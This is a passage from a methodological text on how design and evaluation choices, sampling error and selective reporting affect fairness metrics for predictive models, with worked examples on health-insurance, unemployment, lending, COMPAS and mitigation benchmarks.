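An analyst can also rank decisions by the most harm they can do, using the maximum and the range instead of the average and the variance. Rewolinski and colleagues simulated 4,096 universes in which one decision had no effect unless six others were all switched on, in which case it cut accuracy by 0.30. That decision ranked last of the twelve by average effect and first by worst case. Ranking by worst case could help an auditor find a rare combination of settings that harms a group. But it would also pick out the noisiest universes, a serious drawback if a metric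 depends on a handful of people.

### How much the smallest group could explain

The method of splitting the data is an odd choice for the most influential decision, and Simson and colleagues also called its strong effect surprising. A random split of a large dataset already gives both parts nearly the same proportions of every common category, so stratifying the split should hardly change what a model learns about large groups, though it can matter a great deal for very small ones.

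The smallest of the nine racial groups makes up about 0.01% of the data, or one person in 10,000. Because the equalized odds gap uses the largest difference between any two groups, those few people can determine the score of the whole system. A test set of 30,000 would contain about three of them. Suppose that one of the three has public insurance. The group's true-positive rate is then either 0 or 1, depending on a single prediction. The table shows the resulting gap in true-positive rates if all the larger groups have exactly the same rate as one another:

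| Cutoff | Rate in every larger group (invented) | Gap if the model predicts coverage for that person | Gap if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% treated as lacking coverage | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Score of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Under the first cutoff, the model predicts coverage for nine people in ten. The gap is tiny unless the small group's only insured member in the test set scores in the lowest tenth, when it rises to almost 1. The split determines who that person is, and with a fixed seed each stratification option produces its own split. FANOVA would then show a large effect of stratification and a large interaction with the cutoff, as it did, even if the model treated all the larger groups alike. If no insured member of the small group is in the test set, the true-positive rate is zero divided by zero, and a program that records this as 0 also produces a gap near 1.

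This explanation is an inference from the published design, and Simson and colleagues did not test it. If it is correct, much of the spread comes from changing the test data, which is closer to an evaluation decision than to a difference between models.

The low end of the range needs checking as well. Some models had an F1 score of 0, which means they correctly identified nobody as having coverage. A model that predicts "no coverage" for everyone has true-positive and false-positive rates of 0 in every group, so its gap is 0 even though the model is useless.

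Simson and colleagues repeated the entire multiverse with five other seeds and found highly similar distributions of the gap and highly similar importances, so one unlucky seed can't explain the range. But a stable distribution doesn't show that each design gets a similar score under every seed. Rolling 61,440 dice six times would produce six nearly identical histograms, even though hardly any die would show the same number every time.

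The stable importances are more informative, because pure noise in each universe would give stratification an importance near zero. They show that universes with the same type of split tend to have similar gaps, but not that the same type is fairest each time, because importance doesn't indicate whether a choice widens or narrows the gap. If stratifying by race gave the largest gaps with one seed and the smallest with the next, its importance could be high in both runs.

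An analyst could settle much of this with the six runs by computing how far each design's gap moves between seeds and comparing that with the differences between designs. Repeating FANOVA without the groups that have only a few insured or uninsured members in the test set would show how much the result depends on them, though those groups would still belong in any report on the system's fairness. Without such checks, the range from 0 to 1 is good evidence that a maximum over very unequal groups is an unstable metric, but weak evidence about how much design decisions change the way a system treats people.

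The same doubt applies to the low correlation with performance. Noise in a metric weakens its correlation with other variables, so the value of 0.149 doesn't establish that a developer could make the system fairer without reducing its performance. Simson and colleagues did find a slight trade-off when they measured performance by balanced accuracy.

### 900 models of long-term unemployment

Employment offices in several countries have tried models that predict which job seekers will be out of work for a long time. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, built 900 such models from German social security records. The main task was to predict, when someone became unemployed, whether they would stay unemployed for more than a year. The study compared broad groups defined by gender and nationality, using 89,710 test cases from 2016, so each person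 had far less influence on the results than in the health-insurance study.

The models differed in six decisions: the amount of training data, the years it came from, the personal characteristics left out, whether to drop non-German people from training, scaling, and the type of model. The options for these decisions give $3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 5 = 900$ combinations.

Broden and colleagues studied how each model handles doubt. An office might automate the clear cases and send the others to a caseworker, and this would be unfair if the model were overconfident about one group. They used conformal prediction, which lets a model give more than one answer when it is unsure:

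1. Train a model that gives a probability to each outcome.
2. Take cases the model hasn't seen (here, 86,692 from 2015). For each, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.
3. Find the value $q$ that about 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
4. For a new person, list every outcome for which 1 minus the probability is at most $q$.

Suppose $q$ is 0.7. If the model gives 0.8 to short and 0.2 to long unemployment, the list contains only "short"; "long" is left out because $1 - 0.2$ exceeds 0.7. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the list contains both outcomes, and the office knows the prediction is uncertain. Coverage is the share of people whose list includes what actually happened. The method guarantees coverage of at least 90% overall if new cases resemble those in step 2, but it guarantees no level of coverage for any particular group.

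| Group | Median coverage across the 900 models |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.2% |
| Women | 91.0% |
| Non-German people | 91.1% |
| Non-German men | 92.7% |
| Non-German women | 88.6% |

Coverage for non-German people as a whole seems to match everyone else's, but only because above-target coverage for non-German men offsets below-target coverage for non-German women. Coverage for the non-German groups also varied far more from model to model.

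Some of that variation came from the type of model. Random forests and gradient boosting gave the shortest lists, so a developer looking for confident predictions would favour them, but they also lowered coverage for non-German women by about 2 percentage points compared with logistic regression. Leaving the continuous variables unscaled raised that coverage by about 3 points, and dropping all non-German people from the training data changed it by only 0.1 points.

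The strength of the evidence for the 1.4-point shortfall among non-German women depends on how many of them are in the test data. With 500, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 points, so sampling error alone would often produce a shortfall that large. With 5,000, the margin would be 0.8 points. The 900 models are not independent tests of the shortfall, because they all made predictions for the same people. When Broden and colleagues reran the analysis with five new seeds, the main sources of variation in the length of the lists stayed the same.

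These effects amount to a few percentage points, while results in the health-insurance study spanned the full range from 0 to 1. This contrast is what one would expect if tiny groups caused the wider range, but it doesn't prove that they did, because coverage and the equalized odds gap are different measures.

To choose among the models, Broden and colleagues suggest first removing those that are too uncertain to be useful. If the office automates most decisions, they would then favour models with equal coverage across groups, so that unnoticed errors don't fall mainly on one group. If caseworkers decide most cases, they would favour models with equal list lengths across groups, because caseworkers may treat people worse when the model's prediction for them seems uncertain.

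### Using the spread to find a fairer model

When many designs perform equally well, a developer has room to choose a fairer one. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, use the title phrase for equally accurate models that differ in how they work or in what they predict. Accuracy counts errors without regard to who bears them. Suppose a lender tests two models on 100 people from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. Each model makes 40 errors, so both are 80% accurate:

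| | Errors in the first group | Errors in the second group | Approved | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 wrong approvals | 20 wrong refusals | 70 and 30 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 10 of each kind | 10 of each kind | 50 and 50 | 0 |

A lender that chooses a model on accuracy alone could end up with either. The choice also affects which individuals are approved, as retraining a model does. *Adapting Multiverse Analysis for Prediction* (2026) presents a dashboard that shows this effect for one person at a time, with a case study on predicting reoffending.

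The choice among equally accurate models can have legal consequences. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group needs a business justification, and it can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative almost always exists for a predictive model, because a company is very unlikely to have found the model with the smallest disparity among all those of equal accuracy. Finding that model is hard, but with some effort a developer can almost certainly find an equally accurate one with less disparity than the first.

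In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), retrained models often showed a spread of about 20% in disparate impact, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The paper also gives a rule for when to stop searching for less discriminatory models, based on an upper limit on how much more the developer could gain. Its datasets were public and fairly small, so a lender with detailed credit histories might see a different spread.

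These spreads were measured on particular datasets. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that a developer can nearly always find a fairer model in hindsight for a fixed set of people, but it is much harder to know how that model will treat people it hasn't been tested on. The developer can pick a model whose errors happened to make it look fairer on the people in the dataset.

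Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software designed to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women. They repeated the process with ten random splits into training and test data. The last column of the table shows the split on which logistic regression did best:

| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on that one split |
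|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |

Logistic regression was the least fair model type by a factor of about two, but a developer who used only that split would have reported it as the fairest. Black and colleagues found the same reversal on German Credit, although that dataset doesn't reliably record sex. They coined "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, for selecting models, deliberately or by accident, on fairness results that won't hold elsewhere.

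Simson and colleagues also warn against simply choosing the universe with the best score. They recommend using a multiverse to find the decisions that need closer thought, then making those decisions on practical and ethical grounds as well as on the numerical results.

### Testing the chosen model on fresh data

An invented example shows how far luck can exaggerate a real improvement. Suppose a developer trains 50 equally accurate models whose true gaps between two groups average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The test set measures each gap with a standard error of 0.028, as in the comparison of Groups A and B in the invented audit. If the true gaps and the errors follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the model with the smallest measured gap will on average look like this:

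| | Average gap |
|---|---|
| A typical model | 0.10 |
| The chosen model, on the data used to choose it | 0.02 |
| The chosen model, on fresh data | 0.07 |

The search did find a fairer model, since 0.07 is better than 0.10, but about two-thirds of the apparent improvement was luck. Real models tested on the same people share some errors that affect every model alike, so the exaggeration is smaller.

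The remedy is to divide the data into three parts before training any models. The developer trains the models on the first part, uses the second to choose one by a rule fixed in advance, and reports the chosen model's fairness gap on the third.

Fresh data remove the bias from selection but not the sampling error. If the third part is as large as the second, the 95% interval around a gap of 0.07 runs from about 0.02 to 0.13, which is too wide to support a claim that the gap is below 0.05. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 on either side of the estimate would take more than seven times as many people. A lender that only needs to show the new model is fairer than the old one can use fewer people by scoring both models on the same fresh cases and using a paired bootstrap for the difference.

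Comparing the models on a small second part leaves more people for the final test, but it makes the search worse. If the second part in the example were four times as large, the chosen model would have a true gap of about 0.06 instead of 0.07, and its measured gap of 0.045 would be much closer to the true gap. With little data, the developer can instead average each design over many splits, as in the first column of the mortgage results. This shows which type of model tends to be fairer, but it doesn't measure the gap of the single model that the lender will use.

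Fresh cases also have to come from the population the claim is about. In a second experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested models in one part of Boston, then applied them in another. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%, and the other three model types also did worse. Testing on a third part of the data from the first area would not have revealed this.

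## Changing how a finished model is evaluated

A finished model's fairness score can still change, because someone has to decide which people to test it on, how to group them and what to measure. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson and colleagues scored each of their 61,440 health-insurance models in 28 ways without changing any predictions.

### Twenty-eight scores for one model

The 28 strategies combine three decisions:

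| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups to compare | All racial groups separately, or White people with everyone else | 2 |
| Groups missing from the training data | Keep them in the test, or drop them there too | 2 |
| Whom to test on | Everyone; the largest region; the region with the highest share of the privileged group; Los Angeles; San Francisco; only people outside the military; only US citizens | 7 |

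For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest equalized odds gaps across evaluation strategies were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the gaps covered the full range from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues looked closely at two models, which had gaps of 0.638 and 1 when tested on everyone with all the groups kept separate. Under other strategies, both models had a gap of 0, the best possible value.

These figures show how much a dishonest evaluator could manipulate the result. They are weaker evidence of how much honest evaluators would disagree, because most of the strategies test different claims. Suppose an agency claims that its model works equally well for all nine racial groups among the low-income people it serves. Of the 28 strategies, 14 merge eight of those groups, another 7 may drop groups, and another 6 test only part of the population, which leaves one that fits the claim. An agency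 that operates only in Los Angeles could defend the Los Angeles test, but only for a claim about that city. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding groups and describe testing on a subset as undesirable, if sometimes unavoidable. They included both practices because researchers use them.

The perfect scores also look suspicious, because a gap of exactly 0 would be very unlikely between large groups. One strategy that could explain them tests only the region with the highest share of the privileged group. If everyone tested there is White, there is no second group to compare, and any model scores 0. The smallest groups can also push the gap close to 1, as they may have done in the comparison of designs, and they have even fewer members in a test on one county. Together, these two effects would give almost every model a huge spread, regardless of its quality. This explanation is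 an inference from the list of options, but it fits the results.

A reader can often detect such changes by checking how many people and groups were used to compute the score. If a company tested its model on 30,000 people but computed the fairness gap from 900, or reduced nine groups to two, it has changed the population or the groups and should explain why.

### Choosing the attribute or the metric

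Simson and colleagues used one metric throughout. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two other ways to get a preferred result. In intra-metric fairness hacking, the evaluator keeps the same metric and tries different personal attributes, such as age or marital status. In inter-metric fairness hacking, the evaluator keeps the same attribute and tries different metrics.

Even when an algorithm has no bias, an evaluator can search through attributes for one that makes it look biased or fair. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was 75% accurate regardless of attribute. By chance, the algorithm looked biased on some attributes and perfectly fair on others.

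For their real example, they trained a logistic regression on a US survey of medical expenditure to predict how much health care people use, then examined 134 binary attributes. For race, four of 12 metrics indicated a bias against White people and eight against Black people. For widowhood, two indicated a bias against widowed people and ten against everyone else.

The eight-to-four split doesn't show which group the model disadvantages. Some of the metrics are redundant, such as the false-positive and true-negative rates, which always add up to 1. The difference in base rates compares how often the outcome occurs in each group, so it doesn't depend on the model. The count also leaves out uncertainty, so a tiny difference has the same weight as a large one.

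A badly chosen metric can still hide a serious failure. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the algorithm's accuracy 70 percentage points lower for one group. Demographic parity showed no bias, because it doesn't measure whether the algorithm selects the right people.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Meding and Hagendorff recommend reporting confidence intervals and widening them when the evaluator tests several attributes. Their printed formula for the interval is wrong because it multiplies the two groups' variance terms instead of adding them. For Groups A and B in the invented audit, it gives an interval of 0.059 to 0.061 instead of 0.005 to 0.115. The intervals they report are several percentage points wide, so the error seems to affect only the printed formula.

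To widen the intervals, they use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. An evaluator who tests 134 attributes at the 5% level will get about seven false alarms on average if the model has no bias at all. Testing each attribute at $0.05/134$ keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The correction changed the results for race as follows, in percentage points:

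| Metric | Difference | Uncorrected interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

After correction, only the interval for the selection rate excludes zero. (The text of the paper names the error rate instead, but the published intervals contradict this.)

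The correction is appropriate for an auditor who searched 134 attributes and reported the most striking one, but it is too strict for race, which almost any auditor would have chosen in advance. If an auditor had planned to test ten attributes, the corrected interval for the error rate would run from −11.7 to −1.1, and the difference would still be significant.

The result of the invented audit depends just as much on the number of comparisons. An auditor who compares A with both B and C makes two comparisons, so the Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.24 standard errors. The interval for A minus B widens and now runs from −0.003 to 0.123. Because it includes zero, the auditor no longer finds a difference, even though the software treated every applicant the same way as before. If the employer also tested irrelevant attributes such as left-handedness and star sign,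 for a total of 134 comparisons, the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.16.

Meding and Hagendorff recognise that fairness hackers may want a non-significant result, but their Bonferroni correction makes one easier to get. The correction protects only against false positives, so every extra comparison helps a company that hopes to find no difference.

There is evidence from another field that researchers sometimes favour nonsignificant results. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, studied 250 articles on animal behaviour in which researchers had assigned animals to groups at random and then checked that the groups didn't already differ, for instance in body size. Chance alone should have produced a significant difference in about 12 of the articles, but only four reported one. The p-values didn't cluster just above 0.05,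 as they might if researchers had adjusted their data until the difference was no longer significant, so Chuard and colleagues think it more likely that researchers left significant differences out of their articles. A fairness auditor whose client wants a finding of no bias faces a similar temptation.

Other corrections are less severe. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* contrasts Bonferroni, which critics consider too conservative, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* extends correction from attributes to analytic choices by treating each analysis a researcher might have run as another comparison. This helps when an analyst reports the smallest of many p-values, but not when a company prefers to report the largest.

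### Putting the burden of proof on the claim of fairness

The underlying problem is that these tests treat the system as fair until the data show otherwise. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an auditor who presumes fairness has to prove a violation, whereas the opposite presumption requires the company to prove compliance.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimist and a pessimist, who judge a model differently when its accuracy is uncertain. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for every group, and it is right about 15 of the 25 people in one group. Its observed accuracy for that group is 60%, with a 90% interval from 44% to 76%. The optimist accepts the model because its accuracy could be above 70%, while the pessimist rejects it because its accuracy could be below that.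 With 1,000 people and the same observed accuracy, the interval would run from 57% to 63%, and the optimist would reject the model too.

A small sample therefore protects a bad model under the optimist's rule, and Himmelreich and colleagues warned that this could discourage companies from collecting data. In their tests on public datasets, the optimist's score tended to improve with more data, but they had used the extra data to train the models, which made the models more accurate. A company with a finished model gets no such benefit from a larger test set, so it still has an incentive to avoid testing.

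Equivalence testing applies the pessimist's approach to differences between groups. Drug regulators have long used it to check that two medicines have nearly the same effect. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose it for fairness audits. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between two groups and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable difference, the hypotheses are

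$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta .$$

The test has three possible outcomes:

- **Pass:** the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the interval lies entirely outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval crosses the limit, and the auditor needs more data.

A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each limit, at 5% each. For the four-fifths rule, Huang and Hooker use a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25, so that it doesn't matter which group has the higher rate. The next table compares four tests of the invented audit:

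| Test | B compared with A | C compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Is the observed ratio at least 0.8? | Yes (0.85) | No (0.60) |
| Is there a significant difference? | Yes | No |
| Is there one after correction for two comparisons? | No | No |
| Is the ratio within 0.8 to 1.25? | Insufficient information (0.75 to 0.97) | Insufficient information (0.33 to 1.08) |

An employer could choose the second row to pass for Group C, or the third to pass for both groups. The last row would allow neither. The employer would need nearly five times as many applicants from both groups to pass for Group B at the same selection rates.

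Under equivalence testing, an employer also gains nothing by adding irrelevant comparisons. To claim fairness for every group, it must pass the test for every group, so each added attribute makes the claim harder to support, and no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. The employer can still cheat by leaving out a group or choosing a very wide tolerance. Huang and Hooker therefore require the auditor to fix all such choices before looking at the data.

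They also found that the formula for the standard error can determine whether a test flags an insurer. They tested whether a pricing factor was acting as a stand-in for race, using premiums quoted by 34 Illinois car insurers. The test measures how much the factor's estimated effect on price changes when the analyst adds race to the model. The standard formula overstates the uncertainty in that change because it treats the estimates with and without race as independent, although both come from the same prices. The test flagged no insurers with this formula and 16 with a corrected one. The data covered one type of driver and used the racial make-up of postal areas in place of individuals' race, so the results illustrate the method but can't establish whether any insurer discriminates.

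Presuming compliance still makes sense when a false accusation would do serious harm. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation from screening for possible ones. To certify a violation, their auditor must show that the lower confidence limit for the disparity is above the tolerance. In large samples, a disparity exactly at the tolerance then has a 5% chance of being wrongly certified as a violation. For screening, where missing a violation is worse than a false alarm, they propose more sensitive tests. With their simulation settings, the most sensitive would flag such a disparity 12.6% of the time.

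The screening tests include a comparison between two random halves of the same group, which contains no information about whether the model disadvantages that group. By Tang and colleagues' formulas, an ordinary one-sided test with the same 12.6% false-positive rate would detect more violations. Neither certification nor screening can show that a system is fair, because fairness is the null hypothesis in both.

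### Limits for many groups at once

When an auditor wants to know how badly a model might perform for any of dozens of overlapping groups, separate 95% intervals aren't enough, because some of them will probably miss the true value. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed limits that hold for all the groups together. In outline, the auditor:

1. Draws a bootstrap sample from the test data.
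2. Measures how far each group's disparity in this sample is from the observed one, adjusting for the size of the group.
3. Records the largest of these deviations.
4. Repeats the process many times and finds the value that 95% of the recorded deviations don't exceed.
5. Uses that value to set the limit for every group.

Black women under 25 are also women under 25, so the sampling errors for the two groups tend to be correlated. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, resampling accounts for this overlap, so it avoids some unnecessary widening of the confidence intervals.

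The guarantee applies to large samples. In simulations with 200 test cases, limits meant to hold for all groups at once in 90% of trials did so in 81% to 87%. With 1,600 cases, they did so in 88% to 91%. An auditor with little data should therefore treat the stated confidence level as somewhat optimistic.

Cherian and Candès use a stricter standard for certifying that a model works well for a group than for flagging a problem, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. They require a high probability that all certificates are correct. For flags, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows a small share to be wrong.

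### When two metrics express different values

Better statistics can't resolve every disagreement about fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was more likely to give a medium or high risk score to Black defendants than to White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but say they can't claim either side did it intentionally.

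Cherian and Candès reanalysed the data, treating a score of 5 or more as high-risk, and found evidence for both sides. With 90% confidence, the reoffending rate among defendants rated high-risk was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants. A high-risk rating was therefore no less reliable for Black defendants as a group, as Northpointe had argued. But the audit also flagged young Black defendants, and nearly every group under 25, for false-positive rates more than five points above average. When the attribute was sex instead of race, high-risk ratings were less reliable than average for women, even by Northpointe's preferred measure.

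The two measures conflict for a mathematical reason. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends and PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have different values of $p$ but the same PPV and true-positive rate, their false-positive rates must differ unless the predictions are perfect. An invented example shows the choice for two groups of 1,000 people:

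| | Group X | Group Y with equal PPV | Group Y with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 300 (60%) | 240 (60%) | 240 (60%) |
| Others rated high-risk | 200 (40%) | 160 (27%) | 240 (40%) |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 50% |

In the middle column, people rated high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are more likely to be rated high-risk in X than in Y. In the last column, that difference disappears because 80 more people in Y are wrongly rated high-risk. As a result, people rated high-risk in Y are less likely to reoffend than those in X.

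More applicants from Group C would reduce the uncertainty about its impact ratio, but more data wouldn't resolve the conflict between PPV and the false-positive rate. If C's ratio changes because an auditor merges C with B, the solution is to use the groups named in the claim. The choice between PPV and the false-positive rate depends on which harm matters more for the intended use. A judge comparing defendants' scores needs them to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk.

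Averaging solves neither problem. In the middle column of the table, the gap is 0 for PPV and 0.13 for the false-positive rate, and their average of about 0.07 doesn't correspond to either harm. In the invented hiring audit, the lowest impact ratios under the three ways of forming groups are 0.60, 0.835 and 0.85. Their mean, 0.76, fails the four-fifths rule, but their median, 0.835, passes, so averaging only gives the evaluator another choice. Reporting the four counts behind each group's error rates is more useful, because readers can compute both metrics from them and see whether the evaluator left out an unfavourable one.

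## Testing whether one bias-mitigation method beats another

Many fairness papers propose a bias-mitigation method, a technique for reducing the differences in how a model treats groups. Some methods alter the training data, some alter the training procedure, and others adjust the scores or decisions of a finished model. The papers typically claim that method X leaves a smaller gap than method Y at the same accuracy. Sampling error, random seeds and analytic choices affect this comparison as they affect any single gap. The researchers may also have given X better conditions than Y.

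### What a fair comparison holds equal

Tuning is the easiest condition to get wrong. Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and across settings of similar accuracy their gaps average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the researchers try 50 settings for X and keep the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be about 0.055. If they run Y once with default settings, its gap will be about 0.10, so X will look better by about 0.045 only because they tuned it more.

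The two methods should also be compared using the same type of model, the same prepared data and the same split into training and test data. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that alter training, reports that inconsistent data preparation and splits have led to unfair comparisons in earlier research. Readers often can't check for such inconsistencies because many papers don't state which inputs and groups they used.

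A comparison of single results can also be inconclusive. If X has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10, while Y has 0.78 and 0.06, X is more accurate but Y has the smaller gap. Many methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so researchers can vary it and plot the highest accuracy each method reaches for each maximum allowed gap. X is better only if its curve is higher throughout. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how large a gap the user will tolerate.

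### An early benchmark and its untuned baselines

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared four published methods with ordinary classifiers on five datasets. All the methods used the same ten random splits, and methods that accepted the same type of input received identical data. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. Each method's results varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues considered a single split insufficient.

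Data preparation also affected the results. One method edits the input data so that each variable has the same distribution in every group. When Friedler and colleagues combined this method with a support vector machine, it was consistently more accurate with race coded as two categories instead of several. The coding affected its impact ratio less than its accuracy.

Some of the variation between splits was probably sampling error. The smallest dataset covered 118 firefighters, so each of its test sets had only about 39 people.

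Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, found another possible cause when they inspected the benchmark's code. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings, even where a fairness method relied on one of those classifiers. They had also used the test data to choose the best settings, instead of keeping them for a final check.

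Schelter and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by running 1,344 analyses of the German Credit dataset with 16 seeds. In many cases, tuning the ordinary classifier made the results more accurate and less variable in fairness. They concluded that poor tuning might have caused the instability in the earlier benchmark. The evidence is limited because each test set had only 200 people and the dataset doesn't reliably record sex. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the original results directly.

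In a second experiment, on the firefighter data, logistic regression often had an accuracy below 50% when the numerical inputs weren't rescaled, while decision trees were unaffected. A researcher who skipped this routine step could make a tree-based method look better than one that uses logistic regression. Other choices mattered less; in the Adult data, for example, including people with missing values instead of deleting them didn't significantly change the impact ratio.

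As with the paired bootstrap, researchers who use several splits should report the difference between the methods on each split. If X's gap ranges from 0.04 to 0.12 and Y's from 0.06 to 0.14, the ranges mostly overlap, but X's gap could still be 0.02 smaller on every split.

### Separating the method from the model beneath it

One of the simplest mitigation methods sets a separate threshold for each group on a trained model's scores. Researchers have often used it as a baseline. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors made it look worse than it is: researchers required it to equalize error rates exactly while allowing their own methods a small gap, and they compared methods that used different underlying models.

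Their remedy treats both problems as a choice of thresholds. Let $R$ be a person's score and $t_g$ the threshold for group $g$. For a permitted gap $r$, the analyst solves

$$\max_{t}\ \Pr(\hat{Y}=Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{EO gap} \le r, \qquad \text{where } \hat{Y}=1 \text{ if } R \ge t_G .$$

Setting $r=0$ gives exact equality. Removing the limit on $r$ gives the most accurate decisions that the scores allow, whatever the gap. Cruz and Hardt call this second operation "unprocessing", because it undoes the fairness adjustment and shows how good the underlying scores are. An invented comparison illustrates the difference it can make:

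| Model and thresholds | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one threshold | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression, exact equality | 0.74 | 0 |
| New fairness method, using boosted trees | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| New method's scores, no limit on the gap | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| New method's scores, gap of at most 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

A paper that reported only the first three rows could say that its method beats separate thresholds by five points of accuracy. The last two rows show that separate thresholds do just as well when applied to the new method's scores. The apparent advantage came from a better predictive model and a looser limit on the gap.

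Cruz and Hardt tested this on five prediction tasks from US census data, comparing the four largest racial groups. For each task they trained 20 types of model, 16 of which included a fairness method, with 50 random settings each. They picked the model with the highest accuracy on validation data before any adjustment, set its thresholds for a range of permitted gaps between groups, and measured the results on separate test data.

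On all five tasks, the adjusted versions of that one model matched or beat all 1,000 original models at every level of the gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The result also held with only two racial groups and on a medical dataset, for a total of 11,000 models. Each census test set had more than 100,000 people, so finding no detectable advantage for other methods is stronger evidence than it would be on a small benchmark.

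The other fairness methods may still be useful. On three of the five tasks, the model with the best scores came from one of them. These methods might have improved prediction, but the result could also be due to chance. The best-scoring models all used gradient boosting, and five of the six types of model based on it included a fairness method. If all six types were equally accurate, the best-scoring model would include a fairness method five times out of six on average.

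The study covers only tabular data, equalized odds and methods with usable code. Separate thresholds require the decision-maker to know each person's group and treat groups differently, which the law may not allow. Exact equality can require random decisions for some people, and in Tomar's audits a separate-threshold method usually lost too much accuracy to be recommended. A method that doesn't use group membership when making decisions could therefore be the better choice for a lender, even if its curve is slightly lower.

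### Rankings across 44 datasets

Large tests on one source of data can't show whether a ranking of methods holds on other data. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with software that prepares them consistently. They cite a 2021 comparison by Agrawal and colleagues as evidence that the performance of mitigation methods depends strongly on the dataset and how researchers process it.

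FairGround standardizes how researchers load and split the data, fill in missing values, code categories, define the target and form groups. Users can change these defaults, but the software makes each choice visible. For methods that need two groups, it merges people into a majority and a minority by default.

Simson and colleagues combined the datasets with different protected attributes to create 136 scenarios. They ran seven mitigation methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each, with five seeds, producing 5,440 models. Many of the methods changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01. No method was consistently best, as Friedler had found seven years earlier. For all seven methods, an important factor was how well the other inputs predicted the protected attribute.

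Learned fair representations performed fairly well in these rankings but had done badly in Cruz and Hardt's study. This method replaces each person's data with a version that contains less information about their group. Cruz and Hardt found that it could achieve small gaps, but with a large loss of accuracy. A ranking based on the gap alone would place such a method high, so the two results may be compatible.

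On the three most popular datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit), three of the seven methods never had the best equalized odds result, but across all 44 datasets every method was best at least once. This pattern would be likely even if the methods were equally good and chance picked each winner. On average, about four of the seven would win on none of the three popular datasets, while each would have only a 0.1% chance of winning on none of the 44. Some of the instability in the rankings is therefore what noise would produce.

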